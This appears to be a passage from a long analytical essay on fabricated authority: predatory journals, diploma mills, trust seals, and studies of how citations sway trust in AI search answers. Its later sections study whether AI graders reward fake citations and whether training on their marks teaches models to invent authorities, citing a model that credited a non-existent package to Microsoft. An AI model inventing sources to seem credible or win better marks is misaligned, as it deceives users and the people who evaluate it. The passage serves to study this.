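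These metrics are hard to classify as fabricated authority. The Index Copernicus Value exists, and a journal that reports its score accurately hasn't invented anything. The claim becomes false if the journal presents the score as a Journal Impact Factor, or as proof of a standing it doesn't confer. Displaying an unfamiliar metric isn't suspicious in itself, since subscription journals did so slightly more often than predatory ones. But the subscription journals tended to display measures such as the five-year impact factor, which has the same issuer as the ordinary impact factor.

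Claims about indexing followed a similar pattern. Of the 93 predatory journals, only six claimed to be indexed in PubMed, the American government's database of medical research, and two in MEDLINE, whereas 47 named Google Scholar. The Google Scholar claims may well have been true, and they gave the journals something to list under "Indexed in", but inclusion there is not evidence of a journal's quality.

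The assessors also searched online for the editor-in-chief and two other people named on each site. They judged that 66 of the 90 predatory journals that named anyone (73.3%) were using at least one name without permission, and that 41 listed false or made-up names. The two groups overlap, and the judgments were subjective. The assessors looked for a mention of the journal in each person's online profile, which a busy academic might not have updated. But the same method raised doubts about only two open access journals and one subscription journal, so outdated profiles are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

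Other contrasts in the study need more caution. Shamseer and colleagues took many of their 56 features from Beall's own criteria, so some differences between the groups only reflect how he had chosen the journals. The subscription group came from leading clinical journals, which makes subscription journals look better than a typical sample would. Spelling mistakes appeared on 61 of the predatory journals' homepages, but they may show only that the staff were not writing in their first language. Of the predatory journals that gave a country, 75% were in low-income or lower-middle-income countries.

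### Hijacked journals

Swindlers can also hijack a real journal. They copy its title and its ISSN, the number that identifies a periodical, and put up a website to collect fees from authors. Journals that exist mainly on paper are easy targets because they may have no website of their own. Early victims included *Wulfenia*, an Austrian botanical journal, and the Swiss *Archives des Sciences*. Hijackers sometimes register a journal's web address after the publisher forgets to renew it, so old links lead to the fake site.

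An author who looks up a hijacked journal's title in an index will find it, because the real journal is listed there. Anna Abalkina, a researcher in Berlin who tracks these copies, studied the Scopus index and identified 67 hijacked journals that had got into it since 2013. Scopus had indexed articles from some of them as if the real journal had published them. For others, the entry for the real journal linked to the hijacker's website. This resembles a diploma mill getting its own address into the Department of Education's record for a genuine university.

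### Tests with a fake editor and a fake paper

In a study published in *Nature* in 2017, Piotr Sorokowski and three colleagues tested whether journals check their editors. They invented a scholar named Anna O. Szust (*oszust* is Polish for "a fraud") and gave her false degrees and a list of invented book chapters, but no articles in any major database. In 2015 they applied in her name to be an editor at 360 journals: 120 with an official impact factor, 120 in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), which screens its entries, and 120 on Beall's list. Forty of the journals on Beall's list appointed her, as did eight in the DOAJ and none with an impact factor. Four made her editor-in-chief immediately.

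Of the 120 journals on Beall's list, 40 appointed Szust and 80 did not. The acceptances show that many of these journals would take almost anyone. They also make it harder to say what was fake, because the journals really did appoint a person who did not exist. If an author had asked one of them whether Szust was on its board, the truthful answer would have been yes.

In 2013, the science journalist John Bohannon tested peer review for *Science* by sending 304 open access journals versions of a fake paper about a cancer drug extracted from lichen. The paper had faults that any competent reviewer should have noticed. He submitted it under the names of invented African researchers at invented institutions, such as the Wassee Institute of Medicine in Asmara. By the time he published his results, 157 journals had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it and the rest had reached no decision. About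 60% of the decisions came with no sign that anyone had reviewed the paper.

Among publishers on Beall's list that reached a decision, 82% accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the DOAJ. The list was thus a fairly good guide to who would publish nonsense, although nearly a fifth of these publishers rejected the paper. Bohannon did not send it to any subscription journals, so the experiment can't show that open access journals are worse than them, as critics immediately pointed out. A few of the journals that accepted the paper belonged to large, respected publishers, including Elsevier and Sage. Most journals seem not to have commented on the invented institutes, although a search would have found no trace of them.

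### The judgment against OMICS

In 2016 the FTC sued OMICS, a Hyderabad-based publisher that ran hundreds of journals and a large academic conference business. In March 2019 a federal judge in Nevada ruled that the company and its owner, Srinubabu Gedela, had deceived their customers, and ordered them to pay more than $50.1 million. An appeals court upheld the judgment in 2020.

The OMICS case covered most of the methods that Shamseer and colleagues had counted. OMICS promised peer review, but its own records showed signs of any review for only about half of its articles. It listed editors who had not agreed to serve and advertised conference speakers who had not agreed to attend. It falsely claimed that PubMed and MEDLINE indexed its journals. It also advertised impact factors that it had calculated from Google Scholar citations, without telling readers that they were not the official figures.

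Many OMICS authors learned that they owed a fee only after the company had accepted their paper, and some then could not withdraw it. The judgment against OMICS is a useful precedent because the court had to decide only whether particular statements were false and likely to mislead, which is easier to prove than bad faith. It did not have to decide whether OMICS was "predatory".

### Disputes over who counts as predatory

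Much of the research on predatory journals depends on Beall's list, which he compiled alone using criteria he kept revising. Shamseer and colleagues, who used the list, note that it included more than one presumably legitimate publisher. The addition of Frontiers, a large Swiss publisher, in October 2015 was especially controversial. Walt Crawford, who writes about libraries, objected that Beall gave no reasons for most of his entries, so publishers had little to appeal against. Beall was also an outspoken opponent of the open access movement, and his list covered only open access publishers. He took the list down in January 2017.

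Some criteria for identifying predatory journals fail when tested. Whether a journal names an editor, for example, does not reliably separate predatory journals from legitimate ones. Shamseer and colleagues found that 76% of the predatory journals named an editor-in-chief, while 26 of the 199 legitimate ones did not. They also concede that a small, new or poor journal may look predatory because it cannot afford a submission system or a professional website. A low fee is one of their 13 warning signs (the predatory journals charged a median of $100, against about $1,866 for open access journals), but an honest journal that serves authors with little money could equally charge a low fee.

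In 2019, 43 scholars and publishers from ten countries agreed on a definition of predatory journals and published it in *Nature*. They said these journals put self-interest ahead of scholarship, and listed the signs as false or misleading information, poor editorial practice, lack of transparency and aggressive solicitation. They sensibly left out the quality of peer review because outsiders can't see it. But a journal could meet this definition without making a false claim, by being secretive and sending too much email. The narrower test that the court applied to OMICS is more useful for studying fabricated authority. A journal that names an editor who never agreed to serve has made a false claim, regardless of the quality of its articles.

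### Customers who know what they are buying

Many people who buy fake degrees know that they are fake. Clark, who edits a newsletter on international credentials, writes in *How to Spot a Fake* that most of Axact's customers knew and that a few were reportedly duped. This goes further than the newspaper investigation he was summarising, which reported that "many" customers were clearly aware. In its guide, JRCERT argues that it is hard to believe that somebody who buys a degree advertised as taking a week expects it to come from a reputable institution.

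Some people who bought fake degrees have admitted that they knew what they were buying. A manager at the nuclear weapons agency told the GAO that his $5,000 master's degree was a "joke". He bought it while in the Air Force because he needed a master's degree to be considered for promotion to colonel. St. Regis University, which American authorities shut down in 2005, had 9,612 customers. Of these, 826 bought at least one doctorate and 41 bought two, according to a newspaper report quoted by INQAAHE. Most of the 41 probably knew that they had not earned both.

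Other customers were deceived. The American complaint against Hamid describes a worker who wanted a high school diploma so he could go to college. He took an online test, and his mother paid Belford $300 after a representative told her that the school was accredited. The family went out to dinner to celebrate when the diploma arrived. In 2012 a court ordered the defendants in a class action against Belford to pay more than $22.7 million to 30,000 plaintiffs, although being part of the class doesn't prove that each of them was deceived. No source gives a reliable figure for the proportion of buyers who knew their degrees were fake, and people caught with one have an incentive to claim they were deceived.

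When buyers know their degrees are fake, the false accreditor has to convince their employers instead. The Air Force manager, for example, needed only his superiors to believe in his university. Such buyers are also paying for the accreditor's website and for a telephone line that confirms degrees to employers who check. The GAO bought two degrees from a business called Degrees-R-Us for $1,515, a price that included this kind of verification service.

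Authors can benefit from predatory journals in the same way. In 2017, Derek Pyne, an economist in Canada, studied a small business school where most staff with research duties had published in journals on Beall's list. These publications were correlated with higher pay and internal research awards. The study covers only one school and can't show what the authors knew when they paid, but it suggests that their employer either didn't notice where the articles had appeared or didn't mind.

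## Which cues convince people

Seals, metrics and lists of editors may not convince people, even though diploma mills and predatory journals take trouble over them. A fraudster who copies a rival's website copies the useless parts along with the effective ones, and a seal is so easy to add that it is worth displaying even if it sways hardly anyone. Shamseer and colleagues counted what predatory journals put on their websites, but we can't tell from such counts which feature persuaded an author to pay.

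Advice to the public has the same limit, because most of it consists of warning signs. The signs also conflict. *A Toolkit for Detecting Fallacious Calls for Papers from Potential Predatory Journals* (Dadkhah, Raja and colleagues, 2023) treats a poorly designed website as a red flag, while the FTC warns that many fake degree programmes have well-designed ones. Both may be right about the frauds they cover, but someone who has learned to look for poor design is badly prepared for a fraud with a well-designed website.

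Dadkhah and colleagues mainly studied the emails in which journals invite authors to submit papers. Predatory journals used more glowing language than legitimate ones, and many reused the same templates. The researchers used these differences to build a tool that scores emails on 150 keywords and phrases. In a published sample of 23 emails, it flagged all 14 from predatory journals, but also six of the nine legitimate ones. Nobody in the study had to decide whether to answer an email, so the results don't show which phrases persuade authors.

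The best way to learn which cues persuade people is to change one feature at a time and record what they conclude. Researchers have run such experiments on the links in AI answers. For journals and organisations, the evidence comes from people who judged real websites and gave their reasons. None of these studies isolated the effect of an accreditor's name or seal, so they apply to fake accreditors only by analogy.

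### Faculty members judging a journal

*Faculty knowledge and attitudes regarding predatory open access journals* (Swanberg, Thielen and Bulgarelli, 2020) reports a 2019 survey of the faculty of Oakland University in Michigan and its medical school. Each person chose a broad field and examined the website of a real journal in it. All the journals were predatory, and the researchers had picked ones that looked polished. Of the 172 people who answered, 60.0% correctly called the journal predatory, 15.1% thought it was legitimate and 25.0% were unsure.

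Respondents who were more senior or had published more were no better at identifying the predatory journal. Earlier training made no significant difference either, though only 22 respondents had received any. Confidence was a slightly better guide. About 87% said they felt able to assess a journal's quality. Of these, 66% identified the predatory journal, compared with 38% of the 21 who did not feel able.

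Respondents who judged a journal legitimate cited its ISSN, description of peer review, article identifiers, impact factor, named editors and professional look. A predatory journal can obtain or invent all of these. Those who recognised a predatory journal pointed to promises of rapid review, an implausibly broad scope, missing information about editors, and a demand for payment in Bitcoin. A more careful fraudster would have avoided most of these signs.

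The 60% figure probably overstates how well faculty can spot a predatory journal. Only 5.9% of those invited completed the survey, and they had already answered several questions about predatory journals before they saw one, a warning that an author who receives a friendly invitation doesn't get. Swanberg and colleagues also showed them no legitimate journals, so a respondent who distrusted every journal would have scored perfectly. The university's other faculty did much better than its medical faculty (69.2% against 43.6%), but that gap may partly reflect which journal each group examined.

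### Two organisations for paediatricians

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge live websites: 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students. Participants could go anywhere on the web and thought aloud as they worked.

In one task, participants compared articles about school bullying from two organisations with similar names. They had up to five minutes for each site. The American Academy of Pediatrics had 64,000 members and published the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, a splinter group that had left the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, had perhaps 200 to 500 members.

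All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians would not choose between the two. Among the students, 15 chose the College and five the Academy.

The College's article had an abstract, a doctor's name and ten references, and seven of the ten historians remarked on the references. "They're citing real journals so I trust them a little bit more," one said. Six of the references led to refereed journals, two to Yahoo News blogs and one to an online dictionary. Historians question sources professionally, but paediatrics was not their subject, and the scholarly-looking list reassured them. Students mentioned the logo, the bullet points and the absence of advertisements. One thought the .org address might indicate a government subsidy, although anyone can register one.

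The fact-checkers hardly looked at any of this. On average they left the College's page after 32 seconds to find out who was behind it, a method that Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One left after eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name and read about the split on Wikipedia. When he returned to the article, he noticed its advice that anti-bullying programmes should not single out any group. Knowing the College's politics, he took this as an objection to programmes that protect gay pupils. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

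Leaving a page to check it does not help if the search leads back to the people who made it. In a second task, participants had to find out who ran minimumwage.com. The site named the Employment Policies Institute, which described itself as a research organisation, but a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels had created both. Every fact-checker, six historians and 40% of the students discovered the firm. One historian searched for little more than the site's name and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. An employer makes much the same mistake by following a diploma mill's link to its accreditor.

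The group was small, and the fact-checkers do this work every day. The scoring also favoured the fact-checkers because it rewarded participants for learning who ran a site, which a search reveals directly. The College's page combined an official name, a logo, an abstract and references, so the study can't show which of these would have been enough to convince people. Participants' spoken comments show what they noticed, but people do not always know what swayed them.

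### Teaching people to leave the page

Later trials tested whether ordinary students can learn the fact-checkers' method. For *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) trained high school teachers in one city's schools, who then gave six one-hour lessons over three months. The 271 students in these classes improved significantly more at judging online material than 228 students in ordinary classes. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) found in *Lateral reading* that college students also read laterally more often after taking an online course. This evidence is weaker because the study compared the students with their own earlier performance, and some people improve simply by taking a test twice.

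*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to assess sources. It measured effects in standard deviations so that results from different tests could be compared. Lateral reading had the largest average effect, 0.55, which would put a typical taught student ahead of about 71% of untaught ones. The three other approaches, which rely more on examining documents closely and comparing them, had effects between 0.35 and 0.42.

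Fendt and colleagues call lateral reading's advantage considerable, but their test of it is inconclusive. If lateral reading and the other approaches combined were equally effective, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 9% of the time (p = .093). Results also varied so much that Fendt and colleagues would expect a new study of any of the four approaches to find anything from a small negative effect to a large positive one.

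More worryingly, teaching improved people's search behaviour by 0.51 standard deviations across all four approaches, but their judgments of credibility by only 0.29. People who have learned to look something up may still misread what they find or not let it change their minds.

### Trust seals on untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for a fee of up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. He examined about half a million popular websites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software signed up for mailing lists, counted the junk email that followed, and tested downloads for spyware.

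| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, which occurs when an offer mainly attracts the people it should exclude. An established shop gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, but a business that sends junk email gains a lot. If the certifier doesn't look closely, businesses like that will apply and be approved.

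TRUSTe had little reason to examine sites closely, since its income came from the sites it certified. It relied largely on what applicants reported about themselves, and some of its rules repeated obligations that sites already had under federal law or credit card contracts. It had revoked two certifications in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a member to change anything.

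BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, required applicants to belong to a local branch and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its sites were more trustworthy than average, but only three were untrustworthy, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Strict checking was also slow. BBBOnLine issued only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

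TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when they first circulated, saying that its process was rigorous, that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to make changes first. None of this answers the criticism, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still approve a group of sites that is worse than the web as a whole.

Stronger objections are that SiteAdvisor tested for problems outside the scope of a privacy seal, such as spyware, and that Edelman sat on the firm's advisory board, as he disclosed. Certified sites may also have failed more often because they were more complicated. When Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, the seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness, but less strongly.

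If the seal was worse than useless, customers should have learned to ignore it, and sites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly, so later members benefited from the reputation that TRUSTe's respectable first members had given the seal. His membership history fits this account, since none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. He had to assume that sites had not changed their behaviour in the meantime.

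Hundreds of companies paid to renew their seals. This is modest evidence that seals persuade, because a company can test a seal by showing it to a random half of its visitors and comparing sales. Edelman also cites research finding that merchants with seals on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers. A cue can therefore influence people even when it is uninformative or misleading.

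### Cheap and costly signals

The condition under which a cue tells people something follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds:

odds that a claimant is genuine, after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of genuine claimants who display it ÷ share of impostors who display it)

A cue should raise a reader's confidence only if genuine claimants display it more often than impostors do, a condition that Edelman derives for certificates. If both groups display it equally often, it changes nothing. In his data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Seeing the seal therefore multiplies the odds that a site is trustworthy by 17/38, or about 0.45, which lowers them from about 39 to 1 to about 17 to 1.

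Impostors will display any cue that is easy to produce and seems to help. Nearly all journal websites, predatory or not, claim to use peer review. A cue distinguishes genuine institutions from impostors only if it is harder to produce without the standing it implies. The economist Michael Spence made this point about education in 1973. A degree can signal ability to employers, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier to complete. A diploma mill destroys the signal by letting everybody buy the degree on the same terms.

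A cue is reliable when it is harder to get for those who lack the standing it implies than for those who have it. A high price alone does not ensure this. TRUSTe's fee was substantial, but a company that spread spyware could pay it as easily as an honest one.

| Cue | What an impostor must do to produce it | What a reader can learn by checking |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | Copy or draw an image | Whether the issuer confirms it, which means little if the issuer is fake too |
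| Reference | Write a plausible title, author and journal | Whether the work exists and, after reading it, whether it supports the claim |
| Licence number | Write a number in the right format | Whether the number is valid and whose it is |
| Register entry | Deceive or corrupt whoever keeps the register | Whether the entry covers the claim in question |

Of the four cues, only the register entry is hard to fake, and even that has been faked, as when an invented London art school got past the Department of Education. It is also the only cue that readers can't see on the claimant's own page. A convincing copy of a register on that page is as easy to make as a seal.

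References and licence numbers are harder to classify. A false one is easy to write, but readers can look it up and find that it is false. That risk may deter a doctor with a career to lose. The risk is smaller if few readers check, and a fraudster who can abandon one website and open another has little to fear from being caught. How informative a reference is to someone who doesn't look it up therefore depends partly on how often other people do.

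### Trust in chatbot answers with citations

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 produced the answers, which were cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some one and some five, shown as small bracketed numbers that revealed a web address when the mouse moved over them. For about half the people with citations, the addresses came from a search for pages relevant to the answer. The others got addresses that the researchers had drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

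Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not significant. Ding and colleagues suggest that the opportunity to check citations reassures people even if they don't use it. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%.

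The main finding, that even random citations increased trust, has weaker support than the abstract suggests. In the main analysis, citations raised trust by 0.394 points on a ten-point scale, but making them random lowered it by 0.268, for a net gain of about 0.13. The only direct comparison between random citations and no citations was for answers that participants had checked. Answers with random citations scored slightly lower there, 7.55 against 7.73, but the difference was not significant. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to ten, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

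Random citations should have looked identical to relevant ones until somebody moved the mouse over them. People checked roughly a tenth of answers, so checking could lower average trust by 0.268 only if trust in the checked answers fell by more than two and a half points. The actual difference was far smaller. People who had discovered a random citation also did not trust the chatbot significantly less on later questions. Some of the gap between random and relevant citations may therefore come from chance differences between the two groups of people. The safer conclusion is that a bracketed number raises trust a little among people who never find out where it leads.

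Participants had less trust in the answers they checked. But they chose when to check, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust. Ding and colleagues think that people check when they already have doubts, which is plausible. Finding an irrelevant citation could also create doubts, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would take a study that required a random half of the participants to open every citation.

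A larger experiment gives firmer support to the idea that false links persuade people as well as real ones. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI search summaries to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. Some participants saw reference links with the answers, and the researchers randomly varied whether these links were accurate or were invented, broken or otherwise invalid. Links increased both trust in the answers and willingness to share them, with no detectable difference between valid and invalid links.

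Links raised trust significantly on three of the nine topics (inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI) but not on the other six, which included vaccines and health care. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and among people who had never worked in technology.

Li and Aral also tested other cues separately. Participants trusted an answer more when they were shown that a high percentage of users had found it helpful than when they were shown a low percentage, although the researchers had picked the percentages at random. Google's own explanation of how its AI search draws on "high quality web results" had no effect on average. Highlighting passages to show how certain the model was about them reduced trust, even when some of the highlights indicated high confidence. A developer who wanted only to raise trust would thus add links and leave out the warnings about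 uncertainty.

The text was the same whether or not the links worked, so participants who ignored a bad link were not necessarily wrong to trust the answer, only wrong to treat the link as a reason to trust it. The study measured stated trust in a laboratory, and people who had to act on an answer might check more carefully.

### What users of AI search prefer

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from a public website where people asked two unnamed AI search tools about things they wanted to know and chose the better answer. Here too, users tended to prefer answers with more citations.

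The researchers then had a language model read the cited pages in about 800 conversations and judge whether each supported the claim attached to it. Users tended to prefer answers with more supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.285), but the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). These are correlations, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may also make more claims or cover more ground, and users liked longer answers. But if users had been opening the sources and penalising irrelevant ones, the two coefficients should have been further apart.

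Citing a well-known source did not always help. Users slightly favored answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and were slightly less likely to prefer those that cited Wikipedia. After looking at some of the rejected answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for current events. Users seem to pay some attention to what an answer cites, at least when they can see the source's name.

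Researchers may be harder to persuade with a large number of citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers had chosen between two AI answers to scientific questions. After adjusting for the answers' length and content, they found that having one standard deviation more citations than its rival lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points. Drawing on a wider range of sources, instead of citing the same few repeatedly, raised it by 1.8 points.

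This does not contradict the experiments on links, because every answer in the comparison had at least one citation. It does suggest that adding more references brings little benefit with readers who know the field and can open the sources. In a separate set of 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that readers who had or were studying for doctorates marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, a fault that readers can spot without opening any sources.

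## Whether AI graders reward invented sources

A model that grades answers often can't look up a doubtful reference as a person could, because developers may give it only a question and the answers to compare. If such a grader gives higher marks to answers that name an authority, training on those marks could teach models to invent authorities. That might be why MiniMax-M3 credited its non-existent package to Microsoft.

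The argument has four premises:

1. Developers train models on marks from graders that do not look up sources.
2. Some of the answers that these graders see cite invented authorities.
3. The graders give an answer a higher mark for citing an authority, even an invented one.
4. Training on these marks makes models invent authorities more often.

The first premise is true of at least some models. Hou and colleagues note that developers often use models instead of human experts to judge which of two answers is better. GPT-4o, for example, rated answers for the preference training of Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Companies say much less about how they grade their commercial models, and some may let their graders search the web.

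Invented references almost certainly reach graders, since Naser found that models often make some up when asked for sources. The other two premises are harder to establish.

### Wrong answers with fake citations

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether invented sources lead AI graders to choose wrong answers. For each of 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they paired a correct answer with a wrong one. A language model then added one or two fake citations and some academic jargon to the wrong answer. One question was what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer was that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong one cited a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that phones die.

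Three models then had to pick the correct answer. The table shows how often they did so with ordinary instructions, with a warning about authority bias, and after criticising their own first verdict. The last column comes from a separate test in which the wrong answers sounded certain but cited no sources.

| Judge | Fake citations | Fake citations, with a warning | Fake citations, after self-criticism | Confident tone, no citations |
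|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 92.8% |

Gemma did barely better than chance with ordinary instructions, even though these included directions to focus on factual correctness and avoid bias.

Fake citations may not account for all of these errors. Yin and colleagues did not report how the judges did on the original answers, so the judges may have gotten some questions wrong even without the fake citations. The rewriting also made many correct answers worse by making them casual or hedged, according to the paper's appendix, though the main text describes them only as unembellished. One denied any link between the MMR vaccine and autism but added, "not totally sure though." A judge might reject that answer because it sounds unsure, regardless of what the other answer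 cites.

The test of confident tone helps rule out these explanations. Its questions came from the same set and its correct answers were also hedged, yet Claude got 99% right. All three judges scored at least 20 percentage points lower when the wrong answers cited fake sources than on this test. The comparison is rough because the two tests may not have used the same items, but it suggests that the citations caused most of the drop in accuracy.

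Even so, Claude chose the plain, correct answer almost four times out of five. Training on its verdicts would still favour that answer over a false one with a fake citation. Training would be more likely to reward an invented source when two answers are otherwise about equally good, but Yin and colleagues did not test such pairs.

### Warnings and self-criticism

The researchers warned judges that fake references and jargon do not make an answer more correct, and that they should not penalise an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure. The warning raised accuracy by about 12 points for Claude and gpt-oss and 24 for Gemma. But the correct answer was always the plain one, so a judge that rejected every answer with citations would have scored perfectly. The researchers would also have needed items in which the cited answer was right to find out whether the warning improved judgment.

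Self-criticism corrected 28 of Claude's 106 original errors, while the warning corrected 62. In a typical failure, Claude identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the cited answer was relevant to the question.

Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a question about what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. Claude chose the answer that he had documented a link with vaccination. Its critique then noted that the research was fraudulent, but kept the verdict because this answer addressed the question more directly. A grader can evidently detect a bad source without changing its verdict. The example is awkward, though, because the paper was real (the journal later retracted it) and the question presupposes that it confirmed something. The instructions also told the critic to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased,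 which made it more likely to leave verdicts alone.

### Earlier tests disagree

In an earlier paper, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues had six models compare 150 pairs of answers before and after a fake citation was added to one answer in each pair. ChatGPT reached the same verdict 66.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% when it judged unaltered pairs twice. For GPT-4-Turbo the figures were 84.6% and 85.6%, so the citation made almost no difference. The gaps for the other four models ranged from 5 to 14 percentage points. Invented quotations and books changed more verdicts than invented web addresses did.

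The measure counts changed verdicts without recording their direction, so a judge that marked an answer down for its fake citation could also look biased. However, Ye and colleagues describe cases in which judges' explanations gave an answer's citations as the reason for preferring it. Labels can have a similar effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled simply as a human's.

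Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *Style Outweighs Substance* when they added references to a small model's answers to try to raise its marks. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. They either appended genuine references on the general topic or spread five to seven more closely related references through each answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the marks fell by 49% and 48% respectively, and the judge often described the citations as "unnecessary".

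This doesn't mean GPT-4o-mini judged evidence carefully. In another experiment, Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each of a different model's answers, and the same judge's marks fell by only 13%.

In Yin's test, the fake source was part of the claim itself, whereas Feuer and colleagues added references to finished answers. Many of their questions were practical, such as how to build a chatbot that reads files, and didn't need a bibliography. The judge was also instructed to value concise answers. Their result therefore shows that padding an answer with references can backfire, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a well-placed fake source.

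References are more appropriate in answers to scientific questions. Hou and colleagues, who found that researchers slightly disliked extra citations, also had four models judge the same pairs of answers. Skywork-Critic, which had been trained specifically to grade answers, was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival. Llama was 2.1 points less likely, and the other two showed no significant preference.

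All four judges preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the human researchers. The measure of range was entropy:

range = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of an answer's citations that go to each source. Five citations to one paper score 0, and five to five different papers score log₂ 5, or about 2.3. A model could raise this score by inventing papers, and these judges had no way to look them up. But the answers came from systems that had retrieved real documents, so the result doesn't show how the judges would treat invented sources.

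Graders may also exaggerate human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that models trained on people's choices between answers can rely too heavily on surface features that are more common in the chosen answers. People who voted on AI search answers tended to prefer more citations, even irrelevant ones, so a grader trained on those votes could learn the same preference. This isn't inevitable, since Skywork-Critic penalizes extra citations.

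Some graders, then, do reward invented authority, but the effect depends on the model, the question and how the answer uses the source.

### True claims that become less believable

A larger experiment tested models on answering prompts rather than grading. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) built AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts containing true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, each with either a real or an invented citation. This two-by-two design separates the effect of a citation from the effect of the claim's truth. The same claims also appeared without citations for comparison.

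Seven models responded to the prompts, four of them only to a subset of about 15,000. Another model, Qwen3-8B, classified each response as a hallucination or not. The table shows the results for claims that came with an invented citation.

| Model | Errors on true claims | Rise compared with no citation | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 points | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 points | Fell |
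| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 points | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 points | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 points | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 points | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 points | Little change |

Khurana and colleagues interpret the errors on true claims as failures of reasoning under pressure from authority. But a model that deferred to authority should accept any claim more readily when it comes with a citation, and so make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. The three models whose errors on true claims rose most did the reverse, as if the citation had made them more likely to reject any claim. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini fit the idea of deference better, but their errors on false claims rose by less than five points.

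Some of the responses marked as errors may have been reasonable objections. Suppose a prompt cites an invented article for the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A model might reply that it can't confirm the article and therefore can't endorse the claim. Qwen3-8B, which received the claim's correct label and some details about the source, might still count this reply as a hallucination. Its yes-or-no marks do not distinguish such objections from outright denials.

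Qwen3-8B is a small model and could not look up the citations. Two researchers checked a sample of 1,500 responses and mostly agreed, but they worked from the same information about whether each claim was true. Their agreement doesn't settle whether an objection to the source should count as an error.

Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points, so much of the effect did not depend on fabrication. That comparison is unreliable for general knowledge, where the original claims had no academic citations. Khurana and colleagues gave these claims authors, journals and years from the other three fields, so a model would have had good reason to object to the citations.

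The paper also overstates one of its main findings, that every model did worst on true claims with invented citations. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42.2% of false claims with no citation, and DeepSeek on 19.4%, both higher than their error rates in the table.

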